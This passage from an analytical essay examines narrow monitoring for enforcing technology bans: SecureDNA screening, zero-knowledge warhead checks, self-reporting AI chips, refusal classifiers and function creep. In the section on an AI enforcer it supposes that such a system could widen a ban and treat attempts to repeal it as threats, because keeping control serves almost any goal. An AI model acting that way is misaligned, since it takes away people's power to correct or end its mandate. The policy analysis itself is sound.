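Most monitoring reveals far more than it needs to. A video that shows whether a suspect was in a certain street also shows everyone else who was there, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. Whoever receives the video can keep it and use it for something else, which is the copy problem. Appointing an overseer to prevent this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows even more and somebody has to watch the overseer. Bostrom's freedom tag, which records the wearer's whole life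 to find out whether they are making a weapon, has all three problems.

Trask and colleagues break the remedy into five parts:

- **Input privacy:** the people who run a check cannot read the information they are checking.
- **Output privacy:** the people who receive the result cannot work backwards from it to the information.
- **Input verification:** they can confirm that the information came from the right source.
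- **Output verification:** they can confirm that the check ran as agreed.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of the others who have a stake in it.

Verification can conflict with privacy. A tax auditor, for example, has to read a company's accounts to check them. Modern cryptography reduces this conflict because computers can now calculate with encrypted data and prove that they did the calculation correctly. An auditor could then search the accounts for signs of fraud and learn only whether the search found any.

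Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard for the surveillance he describes. Several independent parties would have to give permission for the system to operate, and decision-makers would receive only the information they need, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a system that does its official job well and is somewhat hard to use for other purposes, but he says that whether anyone would manage to build one is a separate question.

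Nielsen more ambitiously asks for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He has not worked out a design. He is optimistic because governments have so far designed surveillance badly, usually with little outside oversight and without dividing the work among people with different motives, so obvious improvements remain untried.

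Nielsen is also encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. By harm he means abuse, but a chilling effect can occur without any abuse, and a person who drops a project leaves no evidence of harm that he could count.

A precise system can also serve a bad purpose. A monitor that reported only the names of people who criticised the ruler would be a strong example of structured transparency. Trask and colleagues warn that their tools are "morally agnostic" and that people should ask whom a flow of information is ideal for.

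### Screening DNA orders without reading them

The best working example comes from biology. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, and somebody could order the pieces of a dangerous virus. Companies in a voluntary consortium already screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Customers worry that screening will expose trade secrets, and biologists worry that a public list of hazards would be a guide for attackers. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a free system called SecureDNA that is meant to protect both secrets. An order goes through these steps:

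1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces, 30 or 42 letters long, and does the same with the proteins the DNA could encode.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several separate key servers. Each server holds only a share of a secret key. Together they scramble the piece, but their operators cannot read it or see the final result.
3. The software removes its own disguise and sends the scrambled pieces to a database of hazards that have been through the same scrambling.
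4. Identical pieces produce identical codes, so the database can find a match without holding any readable DNA. It returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed record that the company did the check.

If nothing in a DNA order matches a listed hazard, the database operators learn the order's length and possibly whether parts of it also appeared in somebody else's order. If something matches, they learn which hazard it was. By design, nobody holds a full readable list of the hazards, and a biologist can add a new one without showing it to the operators. The company making the DNA still reads the order because it needs the sequence to make it.

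Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter sequences, totalling 67 million letters of DNA, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had produced. The system denied 0.41 per cent of the sequences, all closely related to the hazards they matched, so the researchers reported no random false alarms. They estimate that the system would deny fewer than 100 orders a day if the whole world used it.

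That is an excellent result, but for chilling effects, a false alarm is any case in which monitoring flags someone who is doing nothing forbidden. The orders came from ordinary customers, so unless some of them were plotters, all of the roughly 600 denied sequences were false alarms in this sense. They affected people who work with dangerous viruses and related ones, and many seem to have been variants of one gene, ordered by a single customer.

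SecureDNA handles this with exemptions. A researcher asks the institution's biosafety officer to approve a list of organisms, and the officer signs an electronic token for it. The researcher then proves their identity with a hardware key that costs US$20 to US$30, or with a one-time code, and the order goes through. Each time someone uses a token to order a listed hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

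The virologist who wants to study influenza would need a token even for harmless strains, because they share much of their DNA with dangerous ones. Once she had it, she could order without delay and would know beforehand which strains it covered. That would remove most of the uncertainty that would otherwise deter her. A scientist without an institution would have to pay a commercial service for vetting, and anyone with an unusual idea would first have to explain it to a biosafety officer.

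The system has run since late 2022, which makes it the most mature of the narrow designs. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) independently reviewed it in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They did not break the cryptography but found that the system failed to confirm who was sending it queries, which weakened the limits protecting the list of hazards. Version 1.1.0 includes their correction.

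When Sherman and colleagues reported the flaw, the SecureDNA team explained that the system's security also depended on detecting and responding to unusual user behaviour. The software for this was not public, and the system's published description did not mention it. There may be a good reason for the secrecy, since knowing what counts as unusual would help an attacker. But a customer who had read all the public documents would still not have known everything the operators watched for.

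DNA screening suits a ban on making particular, known things. As of late 2025 no law required it, so it covered only companies that chose to take part. Screening will also become less useful as biologists learn to design new proteins that resemble nothing on the screening list. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen gradually, and they suggest logging hazardous designs made with protein design software. That would shift the monitoring from what biologists buy to what they are thinking of making.

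### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors work under even stricter secrecy. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors must confirm that the objects they see are real warheads without learning how to build one. The usual solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead, hides the measurements and shows only pass or fail. Neither side can easily be sure that the device has no hidden functions.

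Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed never measuring the secret at all. The inspectors first choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, for example by picking a deployed missile at random. The host country then shines neutrons through its warheads in private and works out how many reach each of a set of detectors. It "preloads" every detector with the difference between that number and an agreed total. When the inspectors later expose an object to the neutrons, each detector shows

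(N_max − N_ref) + N_item,

where N_max is the agreed total, N_ref is the count for the reference warhead and N_item is the count for the object under inspection. If the object is the same as the reference, the last two cancel and the detector shows N_max, apart from random noise. Suppose the total is 1,200 and the warhead lets 500 neutrons through to a certain detector. The host preloads 700, the inspection adds about 500, and the inspectors see about 1,200, exactly as if nothing had been there. They learn that the objects match and nothing about either of them.

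To keep the host honest, the inspectors decide at random which preloaded detectors go with which object. In one example, with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch one time in ten, a cheating host would have a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection. Three independent rounds would reduce this to 0.7 per cent.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the first experiment, which used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. When the hidden cubes had the same arrangement as the reference, the seven detectors showed only noise around the agreed total. The researchers then tested four altered arrangements. Three produced clear differences, and the fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, differed by an amount that chance would produce about once in 77 tests.

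Ten years later, the technique is still in the laboratory. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, tested a related method on uranium plates and could distinguish highly enriched from depleted uranium. Their device has no digital parts. It contains about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry sensitive signals. A modern chip has millions of transistors, which are too small to check this way.

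Kowitt and colleagues concede that somebody could still tamper with a component before delivery, and they leave the rules for certifying the equipment to future negotiators. Those negotiations may not happen soon. Earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers instead of warheads, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

This method suits a ban in which the inspected party declares an object and wants to prove something about it. It cannot find an undeclared warhead, and it needs a genuine example for comparison, which no inspector will have for a weapon that does not yet exist. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest that the idea could be used on personal data, though comparing someone's behaviour with a reference would require a standard example of harmless behaviour.

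The work on warheads is still relevant to the freedom tag. Two hostile governments, advised by leading physicists, have had trouble trusting one electronic box, whereas eight billion people would have to wear the tag around their necks and trust it without proof.

### Chips that report on themselves

Most proposals for narrow monitoring of AI put the inspector inside the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that would measure their own activity and sign the measurements with a secret key that never leaves the device. A regulator could check the signature and be confident that the figures came from that chip. The reports could cover:

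- how much computation the chip had done
- how many other chips it was connected to
- which country it was in

The reports would not show the regulator the owner's code, data or finished model. For the draft agreement on superintelligence, they would be nearly enough to show whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ operations. They would also not affect most people, because advanced AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

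Monitoring becomes less narrow when enforcing a ban requires more information. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss checks on what a training run contains, such as whether the data include material on building weapons. They acknowledge that careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

Hardly any of the technology for this kind of monitoring is ready. Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but a tamper-resistant meter on the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Ansari thinks requiring a tamper-proof meter is unrealistic and proposes the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering leaves visible traces.

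Simpler checks could come sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods the American government could introduce in about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and whether the use is permitted. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

Accuracy is another difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power has many more innocent uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis equipment. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, in data centres that are not trying to hide anything. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs a day and ten of them are training runs. If the software misjudges 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent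 of the other jobs, it will flag about 59 jobs, and five out of six flags will be false. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring based on electricity use alone would mistake climate models or financial calculations for AI training.

Chip reports suit a ban on very large training runs for as long as dangerous training needs many specialised chips. They would reveal little about research, which uses too little hardware to stand out.

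### Automated review of people's work

A ban on research therefore needs a monitor that understands what people are doing. Scher proposes that AI software read the code, experiment logs and research documents of organisations likely to break the ban. It would report only relevant findings, such as a new training method in a program, and a human inspector would look at the work only if necessary. Company secrets would stay hidden from the inspectors. Scher sees difficulties in proving to outsiders that the review takes place every time it should, and in ensuring the software is competent and cannot be fooled.

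For the researcher, this is less like DNA screening than it seems. A piece of DNA either matches an entry on the list or does not, but deciding whether a program contains a forbidden kind of novelty takes interpretation. The software therefore has to read everything, even if the inspector learns very little. It will also tend to misjudge unfamiliar work, as human inspectors do.

AI companies already monitor their customers in a similar way, and this is the closest existing test of narrow monitoring of thought and research. Scher notes that many of them run classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers for prohibited uses. The classifiers mainly cover biology and cybersecurity, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can ask the same question, as can someone repairing a network and someone attacking it.

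*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from the American company Anthropic, reported that filters against helping with weapons of mass destruction raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Like the figures for DNA, this average does not show which requests were refused. If 2 per cent of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals were among them, the filters would block an extra 19 per cent of those requests, and a much larger share of those from people who study pathogens. Later filters may do better, but an average over all users cannot show whether they do so for virologists.

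Companies have responded with access programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched in February 2026. Individuals who verify their identity can use its models for security work that the filters might otherwise interrupt, and companies can request access for whole teams. Like SecureDNA's tokens, this lets legitimate experts continue their work and makes false alarms less disruptive, but the experts become identifiable. That matters little to an employee of a large security company, but more to an independent researcher who works under a pseudonym or someone in a country whose government dislikes people who find flaws in its systems.

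These programmes look better than enforcement of a permanent ban would. A blocked user can go to another company or run a model on a private computer, and the usual penalty is a refusal or a closed account. Under a ban, every provider would have to apply the filter, and a flag could start a criminal investigation. Records of blocked requests also leave out the people a chilling effect concerns, those who never asked.

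### Watching AI systems instead of people

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and Scher expects that they might do most or all of it by the time an agreement took effect. Enforcers could then monitor the systems instead of the scientists. A program running experiments in a data centre has no right to privacy, and Scher expects fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring it closely. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

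But people tell AI systems what to do, and Scher's version of this monitoring covers their requests as well as the model's tool use and answers. Someone who works out ideas with an AI model would expose the first thoughts and false starts that Richards's idea of "intellectual privacy" is supposed to protect. If scientists come to do most of their thinking with AI, monitoring the systems could reveal more about them than reading their email would have in 2013, when they could still think without typing.

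Enforcers could limit chilling effects by monitoring what a system does, such as the experiments it runs, but not its conversations. They would then miss someone who asked the system for advice and ran the experiment elsewhere.

A second possibility is to make the system refuse prohibited requests instead of reporting them. Baum and colleagues compare DNA screening to printers that recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them. If an AI model could not do restricted research, enforcers would not need to know who had asked it to. Scher discusses restricting chips to approved models whose training left out the relevant knowledge or taught them to refuse, but warns that no current method is very reliable.

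Refusal without a report would be much less frightening than an alarm. In the deterrence formula, a mistaken refusal takes up a few minutes of the virologist's time, while a mistaken report could cost her US$80,000. Refusal also works on the "apocalyptic residual", whom no punishment deters. But a determined person can keep trying, so enforcers would want reports of repeated attempts. They could set the threshold for a report high enough that ordinary curiosity never reached it, and tell people what it was.

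### Whether people believe in the limits

Monitoring that reveals only violations reduces intrusion as soon as it works. It reduces the chilling effect only if people know how it works and believe that it does nothing more. Even a perfectly accurate monitor could not guarantee that knowledge or belief.

Some designs require people to take much more on trust than others. The virologist gave up her study once she believed there was a 20 per cent chance that her device secretly reported more than officials admitted. Suppose she distrusts the operators of a DNA screening system just as much. The most they could reveal is her orders, which are lawful and unremarkable. If she puts the chance that a secret report would get her investigated at 2 per cent instead of 10, her expected loss falls from US$1,600 to US$320. The study is worth US$1,000 to her and there is no camera to make her uncomfortable,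 so she goes ahead.

What a monitor could collect therefore matters more than what its operators say they will look at. Unlike SecureDNA, a High-tech Panopticon would have a microphone in every kitchen even if its encryption were excellent, and only experts could judge whether the encryption worked. Engineers who want to reassure people should limit what the sensor can collect before they limit what the system reports.

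People may also react differently to a machine than to a human observer, and experiments on this have had mixed results. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people were more willing to accept tracking of their behaviour at work when technology alone did it. They expected less negative judgement from a machine and so felt freer. This suggests that replacing freedom officers with software would reduce the chilling effect.

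Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, found nearly the opposite in four experiments. People watched by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy than people watched by a human, and they complained more. In two experiments that asked people to come up with ideas, those watched by an algorithm also did worse. In another, people who imagined working in a call centre objected less when the algorithm was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

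The monitors' different purposes may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. People seem to welcome a machine that gives them information without evaluating them, and to resent one that evaluates them by rules they cannot dispute. A machine enforcing a ban would evaluate people, with consequences far worse than a poor grade, so the later study is probably the better guide. Neither study closely matches this case, though, because the experiments involved work and small tasks over short periods and did not test a machine that reports nothing unless someone breaks a known rule.

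Conformity theory also predicts mixed effects. A system that examines only DNA orders leaves people unobserved when they read, argue and speculate, so any pressure to conform should affect only what they order. Software that reads scientists' drafts, however, monitors their work at the stage where unconventional ideas begin. If scientists treat the software as an audience, they may become more conventional even if no human ever sees the drafts.

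### When narrowing works

Four conditions decide whether a ban's enforcers can monitor narrowly without deterring much lawful conduct.

The banned activity must have a **distinctive signature**, a detectable feature that permitted activities rarely share. Without one, the monitor has to collect a lot of context to tell the two apart, and the bundling problem returns.

Enforcers need a rule they can publish, so that people know when they are safe. Where part of the rule is dangerous to reveal, telling people quickly and privately whether what they plan to do is allowed can partly substitute for publishing it. SecureDNA tells a customer at once whether an order is acceptable, and it limits the number of queries so that nobody can reconstruct the secret list by asking about everything.

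The monitoring must raise few false alarms, not only across the whole population but also among people whose lawful activity is closest to what is banned. When some false alarms are unavoidable, an easy way to clear them matters almost as much as how many there are.

Finally, people need credible proof that the monitoring reveals only violations. Independent experts, including some whom the enforcers' critics trust, must be able to examine the whole system and publish what they find. Simple equipment that can't collect other information is more convincing than a promise to ignore that information.

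| What the ban forbids | Distinctive signature | Publishable rule | Few false alarms | Credible proof of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making known pathogens from ordered DNA | Yes, until new protein designs erode it | Mostly | Yes overall, but concentrated on virologists | Partial, since some monitoring software is not public |
| Keeping warheads that a treaty requires a state to dismantle | Yes, with a genuine reference | Yes | Yes, if inspectors repeat the test | Promising, but certification is unsettled |
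| Very large AI training runs | Yes, while they need many chips | Yes | Unknown where owners do not cooperate | Not yet |
| Research into better AI methods | Weak | Only in broad terms | Unlikely for unfamiliar ideas | Difficult, because the monitor reads everything |
| "Easy nukes" | None | No | No | No |

The technologies that meet most of these conditions tend to have a chokepoint already, so a ban on them would have left most people alone even without this kind of monitoring. DNA screening is an encouraging exception. Many thousands of people have the skill to misuse synthetic DNA, and a narrow system can check all their orders without revealing the harmless ones to anyone who doesn't already see them. For research into AI methods, and for any weapon people could make from household materials, no existing design comes close to meeting the conditions.

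## Whether monitoring would stay narrow and a mistaken ban could be challenged

DNA screening can check an order without revealing it to the people who run the check, but their successors could redesign the system to keep readable copies of orders, share them with the police or flag harmless organisms. The fifth premise of the argument against enforcement is that permanence makes the loss from chilling effects worse. This could happen either because monitoring spreads to new purposes or because a society that has banned the wrong thing gradually loses the means of discovering its mistake.

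Small yearly risks add up over the life of a permanent ban. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody starts using a narrow monitoring system for a broader purpose. The risk is about 5 per cent for an emergency measure that ends after five years, but 63 per cent for a ban that lasts a century. To keep the risk over a century below 10 per cent, the designers would have to hold the yearly chance to about one in 950.

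How long each misuse lasts matters just as much. If misuse begins with probability p in any year, and people manage to end it with probability r in any year, then in the long run misuse takes up a share

p / (p + r)

of the time. With p at 1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, that share is 9 per cent. If surveillance makes it so hard to organise against abuse that r falls to 0.1 per cent, the share rises to 91 per cent. Doubling the chance of ending a misuse helps exactly as much as halving the chance that one begins. The real probabilities would change over time, probably for the worse if each misuse made the next one easier.

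### Function creep and ordinary crime

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more exactly as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension even as the system becomes a different kind of system, so people may miss the moment when they should object.

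American states photograph drivers to issue licences. Hussain (2026) notes in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement later used facial recognition to search licence databases for undocumented immigrants. These searches required no new cameras. An immigrant who hears of them has a reason to avoid applying for a licence, and that does not make roads safer.

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would not be narrow even at the start, because he counts on savings from reducing ordinary crime to cover its cost. A version used only to prevent mass destruction would cost the same US$1.16 trillion a year and have no visible benefit in most years.

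That version might still be worth the money. Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, a halving of world output for a decade, would mean losing five years' output. The tags would cost about 0.9 per cent of a year's output at market rates. On economic grounds alone, they would break even if they cut the yearly chance of such a collapse by 0.18 percentage points, or about one in 550. But function creep does not require bad motives. A finance minister who doubts that the danger is so great will want the tags to save money by reducing burglary, and it would be hard to defend ordering freedom officers to ignore a murder they can see on the screen.

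People would also want the data for purposes other than enforcing the ban. In a note on how a society might drift into full surveillance, Bostrom lists targeted advertising, charging different customers different prices, preventing child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and, for authoritarian governments, suppressing political opposition. He also thinks that an invention which made organised crime much larger or more damaging might call for unprecedented surveillance. The argument for the original system can therefore also justify extending it to other threats.

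### A rule that grows

Monitoring can also widen when officials redraw the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, an international technical body decides what counts as restricted research. Its Director-General may change the definition immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

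The 30-day limit offers some protection, since an emergency rule lapses unless both governments want to keep it. But the article does not stop the Director-General from declaring a new emergency on the thirty-first day, and a rule the Council has approved has no expiry date. One government can then keep it in force by vetoing any relaxation. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to withstand short-term pressure to weaken it, but they also see a risk that "overzealous actors" will impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit.

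The power to move the boundary can deter people even before it is used. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the technical body will restrict a given adjacent field. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in that field has a 23 per cent chance of seeing it restricted before finishing. Even a student who fully trusts the current rules might choose another subject.

American controls on cryptography show how far a security rule can reach. The State Department's arms regulations treated cryptographic techniques as a "defense article", and until 1996 the government used these regulations to hold back private development and use. Under a 1951 law, agencies have also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as precedents for containing AI research, but the controls can equally serve as a warning, because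 ordinary banking and private messages now depend on encryption. Opponents of the controls could cite foreign companies that sold strong encryption without being subject to them, but opponents of a worldwide ban would have no such companies to cite.

Monitoring can stay within its limits when those being monitored have enough power to retaliate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's former missile sites for 13 years. Inspectors at the gates could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but Scher and colleagues note that they could not enter the vehicles or the sites. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Each government could have retaliated if the other's inspectors had overstepped, but a scientist under inspection has no comparable power.

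### Capture and surveillance on standby

A ruler or an intolerant majority could also take over the whole system. Bostrom's case for stronger control does not depend on accountable government. He writes that one superpower becoming dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would, in theory, be enough as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned. He does not recommend this, but his argument allows it, so anyone who wants an accountable enforcer has to argue for one on other grounds.

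Safeguards against a ruler do not always protect minorities. Voters may remove a president who uses the tags against opponents, if the president still allows elections. But elections do not help people with unpopular beliefs if most voters approve of watching them. Those people depend more on courts and on limits on what the system can collect.

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is an example of monitoring for political order. According to reports Hussain cites, it links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Officials sometimes intervene based on uncertain probabilities.

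AI is making surveillance tools easier to build. Hussain found that between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. The requests were not a representative sample, and the study did not measure how much time or money the answers would save. Still, a government that needed fewer specialists to extend its surveillance would have fewer people who might refuse the work or leak the plans.

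Bostrom suggests building the surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, which would avoid some of the intrusion. He also quotes a warning from the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials may activate only with a warrant. The officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and dangerous if whoever controlled them panicked or meant harm. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He adds that design flaws might appear only after it had run normally for a while, and that others might copy it without its democratic safeguards.

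Standby surveillance, which stays off until it is needed, suits a danger that nobody has discovered yet. It is much less useful for enforcing a ban on a known technology, because a violator could start work on any day and the monitoring would already have to be running. A government could run narrow monitoring continuously and hold the cameras in reserve, but people would have to trust that the cameras were off, since they couldn't easily tell by looking.

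### How anyone would discover the mistake

Even if monitoring stayed narrow, the ban it enforced could be mistaken. The technology might be less dangerous than lawmakers thought, or someone might be able to build a defence against it. The most obvious evidence, a long period without a catastrophe, cannot show whether the ban is necessary, because there might have been no catastrophe without the ban either.

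The better a ban is enforced, the less people learn from the absence of disasters. Suppose people initially put the chance that a technology is a black ball, rather than harmless, at 50 per cent. If the ban stops every attempt, 50 peaceful years should leave that estimate unchanged. If the ban is leaky enough that a black ball would have had a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster each year, 50 peaceful years should lower the estimate to 38 per cent.

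They would have to learn from experiments instead, and the ban restricts many of the relevant ones. Some evidence could still come from permitted work. For example, engineers can test air filters on harmless particles to find out whether a city could survive a released pathogen, without anyone making the pathogen. It is harder to see how anyone could show that a forbidden way of training AI was safe without using it.

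The draft treaty lets its technical body evaluate AI models that developers have trained within the limits, and the results are meant to inform changes to the thresholds. The Director-General may share detailed information with governments or the public only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This condition gives a clear reason to publish evidence that the rules are too loose, but evidence that they are too strict would meet it less easily, and critics might never see that evidence.

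The critics best able to challenge the ban are people who know the restricted subject, and the draft treaty would let inspectors interview them and track their employment. A critic who exceeded the training limits without permission, even just to test whether the limits were necessary, would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to create superintelligence. An honest sceptic could have the same skills, read the same papers and ask the same questions as someone planning to violate the ban.

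Secrecy puts critics at a further disadvantage. Bostrom notes that opponents of a ban might call a government dangerously unaccountable to its citizens if it justifies drastic measures with secret information. The government cannot answer them fully even if the information is genuine, and it can give the same incomplete answer if the information is mistaken.

The people who could contribute will also retire. If careers last 40 years and researchers' ages are evenly spread, a quarter of those with experience of the banned work will retire every decade. The draft calls for a review conference every three years, so by the thirteenth, in year 39, almost nobody attending would have done the research before the ban. Younger experts would have learned the subject from the enforcers, if at all, and would have no experience of life without monitoring to help them judge its drawbacks.

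A country that correctly concluded that the ban was unnecessary could not easily demonstrate this by leaving the draft treaty. A government may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then appeared to be developing superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The treaty allows this because its drafters believe that one violation anywhere could kill everyone.

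### An enforcer without human motives

Some of these problems come from ambition, fear and resentment, which an AI enforcer might lack. Others would remain whoever enforced the ban.

| Problem | With human officials | With an AI enforcer that lacks human motives |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse for ordinary crime | Politicians want arrests and savings | Remains if people choose its tasks |
| A growing rule | Officials fear blame and want larger budgets | Those causes disappear, but a broad goal could have the same effect |
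| Capture | A ruler needs many people to cooperate | Easier if a few people can reprogram it, harder if nobody can |
| Missing evidence | The necessary research is restricted | Unchanged |
| Critics who look like suspects | Officials may also resent criticism | No resentment, but critics' work still resembles violations |
| No memory of life without monitoring | Officials grow up under the ban too | Unchanged for the people it watches |

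If designers tell an AI system to minimise the chance that anyone ever builds a banned weapon, it could extend the ban to neighbouring fields even if it does not want power, because each new restriction will nearly always reduce that chance a little. It has no reason to stop unless they also tell it how much the lost research is worth. Keeping control is useful for almost any long-term goal, so the system might also treat an attempt to repeal the ban as a threat.

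The designers would have to decide who could change the enforcement system. If a small committee could rewrite its instructions, anyone who took over the committee would also control enforcement. Letting nobody change them would prevent this, but a parliament that discovered a mistake would be unable to correct it. Requiring several independent institutions to agree to any change would be a compromise, similar to the shared permission that Bostrom suggests for surveillance by structured transparency.

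The draft treaty banning superintelligence forbids an AI able to destroy humanity. A system that could watch everybody, outwit skilled violators and command a police force might come close to that. Enforcers of this particular ban would therefore have to use weaker systems and keep people in charge of them, so human motives would again affect enforcement.

### Remedies

Making a ban easier to correct also makes it easier to lift by mistake. The draft would have 33 review conferences in its first century. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading governments to lift a necessary ban, the chance of that error within the century would be 28 per cent, and with a black ball they might have no chance to correct it. The safest remedies therefore make it easy to question the ban and reduce its enforcement, but keep the central prohibition hard to remove.

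**Expiry dates** shift the burden of persuasion from a rule's opponents to its supporters. Suppose that a monitoring rule is useless and that each of the two governments on the Council independently has an even chance of noticing. If both must agree to repeal the rule, it has a 25 per cent chance of ending. If it expires unless both renew it, the chance is 75 per cent. For a vital rule, however, expiry is dangerous. If each government has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to drop it, the chance of losing the rule is 0.25 per cent under repeal and almost 10 per cent under expiry. Expiry dates are better suited to outlying measures, such as interviews with scientists in adjacent fields, than to the limit on the largest training runs.

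Licensed research sites could supply evidence that permitted work cannot. The draft already allows the technical body to authorise some training above the forbidden threshold under its own oversight, for purposes such as safety evaluations. A licensed site could also investigate whether the threshold was too low. Its staff might have little incentive to report that it was, since they would lose their monopoly if the ban ended. Two sites with rival leaders, each free to publish its conclusions but not dangerous methods, would be more credible. No site would be safe enough if a single experiment could destroy civilization. Licensed sites could also leak secrets. Bostrom expects careless or disgruntled employees of secure laboratories to let them slip and spies to carry them abroad.

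**Protected advocacy** would give people a legal right to argue for repeal and forbid enforcers from treating criticism as grounds for suspicion. The draft has strong protections for whistleblowers, including asylum for them and their families, but only for people who report violations of the treaty or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An inspector who revealed that colleagues were applying a lawful rule far too broadly would probably not qualify. Extending the protections to such inspectors would have few drawbacks. Critics whose evidence was dangerous to publish could present it to a closed panel that included sceptics of the ban.

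Individuals have no **independent appeal**. Under the draft, scientists can ask the research division to clarify or change a boundary, but the same division draws the boundary. Only governments can start the formal dispute process. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but a scientist whose project has stopped has no such deadline. A separate tribunal could give scientists a deadline and award compensation for false alarms. Its judges would need secure terms of office, because the Council can recall the Director-General and would presumably want similar power over them.

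**Limits on data use** would stop officials from using a ban's records in ordinary prosecutions, immigration cases or tax disputes. They would slow function creep only if somebody could enforce them against the agencies that held the records. The draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, for verification efforts that draw on their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a secrecy rule from intelligence-sharing agreements, which bars disclosing shared information to third parties without the supplying agency's consent. They note that the third parties may include oversight bodies, in which case the rule protecting a scientist's privacy could also prevent a court from learning that someone had violated that privacy.

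The science fiction writer David Brin proposed that the public and the government watch each other. In his 1997 book, *The Transparent Society*, he argued that freedom is safest when all citizens know enough to hold each other accountable. Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replied that mutual disclosure maintains a balance of power only between people who are already about equally powerful. If a police officer and a suspect each learn everything about the other, the officer can still make an arrest. Brin (2008) defended reciprocal accountability in a response titled *In Defense of a Transparent Society*.

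Schneier is right about an isolated citizen, but an officer's conduct can also be visible to judges, journalists and voters, who have more power than the suspect. The missile inspections of the 1980s and 1990s worked on Brin's principle because the two governments were nearly equals. Brin's proposal could also add to chilling effects. If everyone can see what everyone else does, people have to worry about their neighbours' opinions as well as the government's, and conformity theory predicts that they will behave more conventionally. Enforcers could avoid this by publishing records of their own conduct, such as whom they questioned, why, and how often they were wrong, while keeping the records of ordinary people closed.

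### Comparing the risks of tyranny

One argument against global control is that governments have carried out most of the largest mass killings, often of their own citizens. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government with total surveillance would have the same internal incentives as existing states, including the temptation to blame an unpopular group for its failures, but its people would have no other country to flee to. It might develop the most dangerous weapons itself to keep its lead over everyone else. It might also suppress innovations that threatened its power, including some defences that could have made the ban unnecessary.

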